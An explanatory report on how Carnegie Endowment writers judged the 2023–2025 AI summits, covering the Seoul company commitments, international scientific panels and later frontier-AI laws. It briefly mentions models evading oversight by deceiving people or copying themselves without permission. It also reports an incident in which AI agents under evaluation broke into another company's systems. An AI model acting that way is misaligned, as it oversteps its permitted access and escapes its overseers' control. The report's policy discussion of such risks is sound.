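# Carnegie Endowment assessments of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits, 2023–2025

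## What did the three summits agree, and who at Carnegie assessed them?

The AI summits are international meetings where government leaders, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the second in Seoul in May 2024 and the third in Paris in February 2025. A fourth followed in New Delhi in February 2026. The first two dealt largely with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

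Writers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed the summits from the start and reached very different views of them. Carnegie's president called Bletchley a diplomatic breakthrough, while a fellow at its European centre wrote of summit "pageantry". To weigh those views, readers need to know what governments and companies signed, which is easy to get wrong because Bletchley and Seoul each produced several texts with different signatories.

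### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

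The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if someone misuses them or if they do not behave as people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, which could differ from country to country. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But the declaration did not commit any government to test, license or restrict any particular model.

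On 2 November, the countries present also agreed to back an international report on the state of the science, and the UK's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the group writing it. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the full *International AI Safety Report* appeared a week before Paris.

The other agreement, backed by a much smaller group, was on pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, which had signed the declaration the day before, are not on the list. The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to build their own testing capacity and to share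 methods and results. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, the first of several state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes a "mini summit" with lower attendance, at which leaders met by video on the first day and ministers in person on the second. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reports that 19 countries were represented.

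Governments issued two main texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. The ten were the same countries that backed the testing statement at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety, and stated in an annex their intent to link their AI safety institutes and similar bodies in an international network.

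The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate Seoul Ministerial Statement. Compared with the Bletchley list, Mexico and New Zealand were new, and Brazil, China and Ireland were missing. The organisers had invited China to the ministers' meeting only. Chinese representatives took part in person, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms, but China did not sign the statement.

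The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the leaders had at Bletchley. They named two kinds of severe risk: a model that meaningfully helps someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

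### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Companies made the most detailed promises of the three summits. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 firms had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China).

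AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a short preamble and eight numbered clauses. The first four clauses contain the operative provisions.

Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside evaluators' results, as appropriate.

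Clause II introduces the risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the company has promised to take a stated action. Each company decides when a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless reduced. It then explains how it chose that point, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are getting to it. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but it makes the final decision, so each of the sixteen signatories could set a different threshold.

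In clause III the company explains how it will keep risks below its thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Under clause IV it must set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway, and it may continue with the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard is good enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

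Suppose a company has decided that real help from a model to someone making a biological weapon would be intolerable. Tests before release show that its new model gives such help, so the company adds safeguards and tests again. It can release the model once the help has stopped. It has promised to shelve the model if nothing works. The company sets the limit, judges the results and decides whether to release the model, though it may listen to outsiders.

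Under the remaining clauses, companies will keep improving their methods (V) and give named roles and enough resources to the work (VI). They will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments (VII), except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance (VIII), which means the clause does not require them to involve outsiders.

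The preamble sets the only deadline, by which each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France. It could change its approach afterwards if it publicly explained why. The companies also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and tools that let people recognise AI-generated audio and video. More organisations signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

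### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was far larger than the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement). The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, 60 in all, while CSIS gives a total of 61.

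China and India signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security, while the US reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which all signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Canadian list, though their absence attracted much less attention.

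The signatories set six priorities, among them wider access to AI, fair effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and a market not dominated by a few firms. They welcomed a platform for AI projects in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and work. In a short paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement contains no shared risk thresholds, although ministers at Seoul had hoped for proposals on them in time for the Paris summit.

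### What legal force the texts have

None of these texts is legally binding. The companies at Seoul described their commitments as voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) treats the Paris statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument, and Shrivastava's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) calls it a non-binding declaration. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul expressed political intentions, writing that they "resolve", "affirm" and "plan", and created no body to check on one another.

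Several participants at Bletchley said that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course, according to the UK government's summary. Bengio welcomed the company commitments the day they were announced but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### The Carnegie authors

Carnegie has centres in several parts of the world, and its writers on the summits worked in different ones. The texts by Cuéllar, Pouget, Csernatoni and Singer introduced below all carry a notice that "Carnegie does not take institutional positions on public policy issues". Under the same notice, the views are the writers' own and do not necessarily reflect those of Carnegie, its staff or its trustees. Carnegie as an institution therefore has no verdict on the summits.

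Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar was Carnegie's president from 2021 to 2026 and had earlier been a California Supreme Court justice. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar 2023), his essay on Bletchley, came out a week after the summit. Carnegie was among the civil society groups at the closed final session, and its staff had helped the British government prepare parts of the summit. The essay carries the disclaimer too, although Cuéllar was president and writes in it about what "we" at Carnegie did.

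Two of the authors belonged to the Technology and International Affairs Program, which studies the governance and large-scale risks of new technologies. Hadrien Pouget, then an associate fellow, looked ahead to the Paris summit in July 2024. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget 2024) discusses France's resistance to the "securitization" of AI by the US and UK, meaning treating it mainly as a security threat, which justifies controls on who may build or obtain it. Scott Singer, a fellow who concentrates on China, published *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025) thirteen days before the Paris summit opened. It compares the Seoul Commitments with similar promises that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024.

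Raluca Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe who works on European security and defence and on new technologies. In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024), she used the word "pageantry" for high-profile gatherings that often yield only symbolic declarations and nonbinding commitments. The article dates from October 2024, so she could judge Bletchley and Seoul by their results, but her comments on Paris were a forecast, made four months before anyone signed or refused to sign the statement there.

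The latest assessments came from Carnegie India's Technology and Society program after the New Delhi summit. Nidhi Singh, an associate fellow, interviewed Cuéllar for a podcast (Singh and Cuéllar 2026). According to the podcast's notes, he is one of very few people to have attended all four summits. Two weeks later, Singh and five colleagues published *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues 2026), a collection of essays that traces the series from Bletchley to New Delhi.

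| Date | Text | Summits it discusses | Written before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | Cuéllar, essay | Bletchley | One week after |
| 21 May 2024 | Cuéllar, comment in a UK government press release | Seoul | On the opening day |
| 24 July 2024 | Pouget, commentary | Bletchley, Paris | After Bletchley; over six months before Paris |
| 7 October 2024 | Csernatoni, article | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris | After the first two; four months before Paris |
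| 28 January 2025 | Singer, article | Seoul, Paris | After Seoul; two weeks before Paris |
| 16 April 2026 | Singh and Cuéllar, podcast | All four | After |
| 30 April 2026 | Singh and colleagues, essays | All four | After |

The coverage is uneven. Carnegie's president published a full essay on Bletchley within days. The nearest equivalent for Seoul is a two-sentence comment by Cuéllar, one of some two dozen invited supporters quoted in the UK government press release on the company commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Two articles and a commentary appeared before the Paris summit, but the earliest retrospective in the table came fourteen months after it closed. Carnegie's writers may well have published other pieces on the summits.

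## Why did Carnegie's president call Bletchley a breakthrough?

In his essay of 9 November 2023, Cuéllar credited the British with a "major diplomatic breakthrough", though he conceded that they had not come close to solving every policy problem involving AI. Senior officials, company executives and civil society leaders had met to lay the foundations of an international safety regime.

Carnegie's president began with safety testing, saying that governments and leading AI companies had jointly committed to test advanced models before release. Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute (both have since changed their names), and he expected a global network to follow. "Even more importantly", in his view, the summit had won support for a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which could be the first step toward a permanent organisation. He was also impressed that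 the UK had brought in China and large developing countries.

Another reason was the trust built among participants. Many of the people at Bletchley were meeting for the first time, and many of the ministers for digital policy were the first in their countries to hold such a post. Cuéllar thought these relationships arguably mattered as much as the commitments, which may be right, though nobody can check it against a document.

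The speed of AI development partly explains his enthusiasm. He expected models trained with perhaps ten times the computing power of OpenAI's GPT-4 to appear as early as 2024. A well-informed industry delegate had suggested that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 might behave in ways humans would struggle to control.

His claim that the summit spurred action elsewhere is weaker. His examples include a White House executive order, a draft code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies and a new UN advisory body. The approaching summit may have sped some of these up, but he gives no evidence that it did, and the G7 code came from a separate process led by Japan.

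### What he thought remained unsolved

Much of the essay is about unresolved problems. Nobody had settled how capable or complex a model must be before it counts as dangerous, and Cuéllar wanted "tripwires" that would trigger closer scrutiny. Leaders also did not know how to "trust but verify" that countries that had agreed to cooperate on safety were behaving reasonably.

Delegates also disagreed about open models, which anyone can obtain and modify. Cuéllar calls the firmest defenders of openness "puritans", but he granted that accessible models, though easier to misuse, could stop a few companies from gaining too much economic power.

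Delegates also disagreed about how broad the agenda should be. Some worried that talk of catastrophe would crowd out discussion of bias, disinformation and job losses, which people could already observe. Others wanted to ensure that poorer countries shared in AI's benefits.

The UK government's summary of the summit lists bolder ideas that participants left for later meetings. One was to presume some models dangerous until their developers prove them safe. Another was to have governments test models early in training.

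### Did 28 governments agree to testing before release?

Cuéllar is wrong in his strongest claim, that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, joined the testing commitment. Those four countries backed the declaration and the scientific report, but not the testing statement.

| Bletchley text | Who agreed | What it contains on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing; countries will work on "tools for safety testing" |
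| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU; Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI | Governments and companies will collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release |
| Statement on the scientific report, 2 November | The same 28 countries, Mexico and the EU | Nothing; it commissions a review of research |

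Only the testing statement covers testing before release, and its wording is weaker than Cuéllar's. The ten countries and the EU recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed on their territory. No government promised to block a model that failed a test or did not undergo one.

The mistake is understandable because 28 countries backed the declaration, and a UK government press release presented the testing plan as building on that text, "agreed by all countries attending". Journalists also conflated the declaration with the testing plan. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quotes the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm and adds that the AI companies "also signed on" to the agreement.

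Careful readers could distinguish the testing plan from the summit's other outcomes at the time. The UK's summary attributes the plan to "a number of countries" but support for the report to "all countries in attendance". Michael Frank, in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, called the declaration a statement of intent and treated testing as a separate promise by seven AI labs to the new British institute.

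The error matters because it overstates the diplomatic achievement. A testing pact that included China would have bridged the main geopolitical divide in AI. The actual pact was between the United States and ten partners, and its text refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests".

China did at least endorse a warning about catastrophic risk and support a shared scientific report. Frank also thought its participation established a common language for discussing shared interests. Whether that amounts to a breakthrough is a matter of judgement. Csernatoni rated Bletchley lower a year later, while Cuéllar was still defending the summits in 2026.

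### Carnegie's own part in the summit

Cuéllar was assessing an event that he and his staff had helped shape. By his account, Carnegie had argued for an international panel of experts and a commitment to test models before release, helped sketch out the idea of an AI institute, and advised on how to make one succeed. These ideas closely match the results he praises most.

His position gave him knowledge that outsiders lacked. The essay is useful for learning what worried the political leaders and company heads in the closed final session: dangerous thresholds, China, conflicting human values and verification.

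Carnegie's involvement also made him less detached. He discloses it, but as proof of the "essential role" such institutions can play in brokering breakthroughs, which makes the disclosure an argument for Carnegie's usefulness too. His one serious factual error exaggerates the success of a policy that Carnegie had promoted. The involvement may not have caused the error, since Axios confused the same texts without any comparable stake. Still, his praise deserves less weight than his account of what people in the room disagreed about.

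### From one proposed panel to two institutions

The scientific panel is the best test of his optimism because it now has a three-year history. On 27 October 2023, five days before the summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out principles for a new organisation. Its seven authors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the heads of two AI companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both companies joined the testing statement a week later.

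The authors took their inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for governments. They listed seven principles. The panel should:

- draw experts from around the world;
- let scientists lead, free of commercial bias;
- concentrate on safety and security, and leave other questions to other bodies;
- protect companies' intellectual property, so that they would share detailed information;
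- avoid any regulatory or policymaking authority;
- develop benchmarks that countries recognise internationally;
- have stable funding, so that its analysis stays independent.

The panel would regularly evaluate what AI could do and estimate when it might reach future milestones. At first, the panel would only find facts. The proposal left open who would pay for the panel and how it would win broad international support.

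Governments at Bletchley commissioned something much more modest. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio and a group of academics would summarise existing research on frontier AI without producing new material or recommending policies. Representatives of the participating countries would advise them, and the UK would provide the secretariat. The governments adopted the proposal's narrow focus and distance from policymaking but created a report rather than an organisation. The British statement does not mention IPAIS, and the evidence for Carnegie's influence is Cuéllar's own account.

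### Why one body could not do everything

By the following summer, the report's one-year mandate was running out and UN members were negotiating a panel of their own. Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop in July 2024 on how the two efforts should fit together. Drawing on that workshop, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could do all the work.

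They admired the interim report but saw its limits. It covered only the risks of advanced general-purpose AI, and Ireland's representative complained that its tone was "excessively negative". A few dozen mostly rich countries took part, under procedures the UK alone had set. The writers also could not use companies' unpublished data, which IPAIS was meant to encourage companies to share.

A broader and more inclusive process could fix some of this but would create other problems. Many governments care more about gaining from AI than about its extreme risks, so a report limited to those risks may not persuade them. A report that covers everything takes longer and gives governments more to dispute. Political approval involves a similar trade-off. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which helps win governments over, but critics have accused the panel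 of softening its predictions for the sake of compromise, and a full cycle typically takes five to seven years, which is too slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

Pouget and colleagues recommended two tracks. The UN would run a slow, broad process in which governments help write the conclusions, roughly as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish a separate report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. That report would have a permanent host institution outside the UN.

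The paper considered three hosts for the second report and found a weakness in each. The network of AI safety institutes had technical expertise but few member countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had long experience with such reports, but its members are mostly wealthy and aligned with the West, and China was unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was less politically contentious but had less secure funding. The paper supported continuing the British-led process until a successor was ready.

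### What exists in 2026

Two tracks now exist, though they differ from the plan. The British-commissioned report continued past its first mandate and became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its leaders soon found a yearly edition too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced shorter "Key Updates" between editions, and a second update followed in November 2025.

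The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and the report states that they had "full discretion" over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. The series still traces its mandate to the Bletchley summit.

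The UN panel instead began with the UN Secretary-General's 2023 advisory body, according to Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). Governments endorsed the idea of a panel in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write an annual "non-prescriptive" report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and shorter briefs when they see a need. Their remit excludes military uses.

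| | IPAIS proposal, 2023 | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety and security | General-purpose AI: capabilities, risks and safeguards | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who controls the content | Independent experts | Independent experts | Independent experts |
| Main task | Assess AI and help create benchmarks | Summarise existing research | Summarise existing research |
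| Regulatory power | None | None | None |

Pouget and colleagues had wanted governments closely involved on the UN side, but that did not happen. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel, and richer countries firmly opposed it. Governments got a separate forum, the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings.

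The result is two scientist-led assessments with overlapping subjects. Bengio chairs one, the safety report, and co-chairs the other, the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The 2024 paper had suggested sharing experts as a way to coordinate, but it also warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on risk and still fail to win political legitimacy.

The evidence on dilution is mixed so far. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains, including culture, the economy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), focused on loss of control. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that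 hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. The incident fell within the period that the industry delegate had named at Bletchley. The panel published the brief within months, far faster than the IPCC could, though Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. China and Russia voted in favour, but Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Inquirer quotes an American representative refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies". The United States raised this objection even though the panel, like the one in the IPAIS proposal, was given no authority over AI. A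 body meant to inform every government therefore lacks the support of the country where many of the leading developers are based.

Independence from industry has proved difficult too. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, yet Oweke counts four of the 40 who work mainly for large American technology firms. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. IPAIS was meant to draw on companies' knowledge without their bias, which any panel that recruits from such a small field will struggle to do.

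The UN panel is also less permanent than the organisation Cuéllar hoped for. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review of the Global Digital Compact. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that review to September 2027.

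## Were the Seoul commitments progress or "summit pageantry"?

Csernatoni's complaint about "pageantry" is part of a larger argument about who gets to write the rules for AI. In October 2024 she described a field crowded with principles and frameworks, most of them voluntary, from the OECD, the UN, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and standards bodies. Governments and technology companies were meanwhile pushing for standards that suited their own interests, a situation she called an arms race in governance.

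In *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published that March, Csernatoni (2024) described this crowding as a "regime complex", a network of agreements, institutions and norms that cover the same subject with no single structure above them. They overlap because regions, governments and companies want different things. Companies tend to favour voluntary principles, or soft rules that don't affect their profits, and resist laws that would restrict the technology.

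In the October article, she treats summits as a symptom of this competition. Hosting one has become almost a fashion, she writes, and summits usually produce declarations and voluntary promises. Since nobody enforces the promises, companies can "pick and choose which guidelines to follow". The result, in her account, is a race to the bottom in which the drive for technological superiority pushes ethics aside. She is particularly worried about military uses and mass surveillance.

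She judges the two summits less harshly than the word "pageantry" suggests. She calls Bletchley "an essential step" toward global safety norms, and says Seoul overcame early doubts about its limited scope, with 16 companies signing commitments meant to increase transparency. But she faults both summits for not producing binding rules to pause the development of high-risk AI.

She wanted each institution to focus on what it does best. The EU would promote its AI Act through international organisations, the Council of Europe would build on its human rights treaty, and the UN would work on unequal access to AI. Summits would deal with fast-moving, high-risk technologies and serve as "launchpads" for binding treaties. Formal coordination would keep these bodies from duplicating each other's work.

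### Is a binding pause a fair test?

Neither summit set out to agree a pause, and Csernatoni acknowledges this about Bletchley. Almost any two-day meeting would fail if judged by whether it produced one. A better test is whether the companies kept their promises and whether those promises led to anything firmer.

Two of her concessions also narrow the dispute. She grants that voluntary commitments play a crucial role in the early stages of regulating a new technology, so the disagreement is about how long those stages should last. She also acknowledges that the binding treaty she offers as a model, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, has vague duties and no robust mechanism for reporting or enforcement, so a treaty can be symbolic too.

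Csernatoni's definition of pageantry also groups declarations with company commitments, though only some of these pledges can be checked. It is hard to say whether a country has kept a promise to "resolve" to cooperate, but anyone can look up whether a company published a safety framework before the Paris summit, as the Seoul signatories promised. That deadline was still four months away when Csernatoni wrote.

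She had grounds for suspicion at the time. After Bletchley, developers were supposed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute examine models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet done so.

### Singer's "floor" and the Chinese companies

Singer made a more favourable case in January 2025. He saw the Seoul Commitments as a minimum on which companies in rival countries could agree while their governments could not. He did not regard them as a replacement for regulation, but thought they might serve as "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent.

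Chinese companies were the obvious gap in the Seoul commitments. Only one, Zhipu.ai, signed, although the commitments' creators had approached others. Singer therefore took a close interest in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced these commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work on them.

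The two texts have a lot in common, including some identical wording. Both include red-teaming, transparency about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for safety. Singer concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. He also thought the Chinese text might foreshadow regulation, because an earlier pledge from the same alliance had contributed to China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

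The Chinese text covers some subjects more fully, including data security and open-source models, but it does not share Seoul's emphasis on red lines, the thresholds at which a company must act. Singer suggested that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on the technology industry. The difference is large because, without thresholds, a company can find something alarming when it tests a model and have made no promise about what to do next.

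Singer hoped that more Chinese firms would join the Seoul commitments at Paris and publish frameworks. The first hope was partly met. The late signatories of February 2025 included the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI and the American firms Nvidia and Magic, according to the news service MLex (2025). Three of the 20 signatories were then Chinese.

The second half did not, and the floor extends to China mostly in name. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three published a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), neither DeepSeek, whose sudden success prompted Singer's article, nor Alibaba's cloud division had signed the commitments by June 2026.

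Singer still wanted the summits to change. Six days after his article appeared, he and 29 co-authors published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), which credited the meetings with securing "concrete commitments" but called for a more formal structure in place of an improvised sequence. Csernatoni, though more critical of the summits, had also asked for formal coordination.

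### Did the companies publish their frameworks?

Most companies published their policies roughly on time. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 policies in March 2025, about a month after the deadline, though xAI's was still a draft. The total was still 12 in December 2025.

| | Published a framework | Had not published one by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
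| Joined by February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Two of the eight are partial cases. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung published a framework for on-device AI. The other six produced nothing that METR counts. The Future of Life Institute found in its 2026 index that Mistral and Zhipu.ai (by then called Z.ai) had still not published a framework more than a year after the deadline.

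This record is better than "pageantry" implies. METR's August 2024 comparison covered three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the March 2025 version added nine. The Seoul deadline probably contributed, since Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, among others, had promised to publish before Paris. But the companies that ignored the deadline faced no penalty, which is the weakness Csernatoni had identified.

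### What the frameworks commit companies to do

A company could meet the deadline with a very thin document. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

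The companies scored worst in areas central to the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider", which leave the company free to decide whether to pause. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

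The standard is demanding because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that adopted every best practice of its peers would still score only 54 percent, but that is three times the median, so most companies could do much better using practices that already exist in the field.

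These scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission reviews of their compliance, but the Seoul text did not require the other companies to do so.

### The retreat from promises to pause

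The strongest evidence for Csernatoni's view concerns the firmest promise made at Seoul, to shelve any model whose risks stayed above the company's own threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may fall behind while its rivals continue.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies had made their conduct depend on what competitors do. This is very close to the race to the bottom that Csernatoni predicted. If each company's restraint depends on the others', one company that presses ahead can release all of them from their promises.

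The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and a different panel might have given the companies higher grades. But the removal of a pledge is documented, and no outsider could have prevented it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised the same policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers thought weakened it, no external body had the power to object or demand a justification.

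Military use, one of Csernatoni's main worries, has also moved in the direction she feared. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. The Seoul Commitments did nothing to stop this because they do not cover military use.

### Which promises became law?

While companies loosened some of their promises, legislators made others compulsory. The best example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, so smaller Seoul signatories may not be covered.

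Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that the law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Developers must update the framework at least once a year and publish any changes, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework must cover models that only the company's own staff use. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

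New York's RAISE Act copies much of this text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early version would have barred companies from deploying models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) doubt whether either state has the expertise to enforce its law and warn that both laws could prove "merely symbolic". Csernatoni makes much the same complaint about summits.

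The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the AI Office a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined. If Mistral's models count as posing systemic risks, the company must give the AI Office the kind of safety framework it failed to publish after Seoul.

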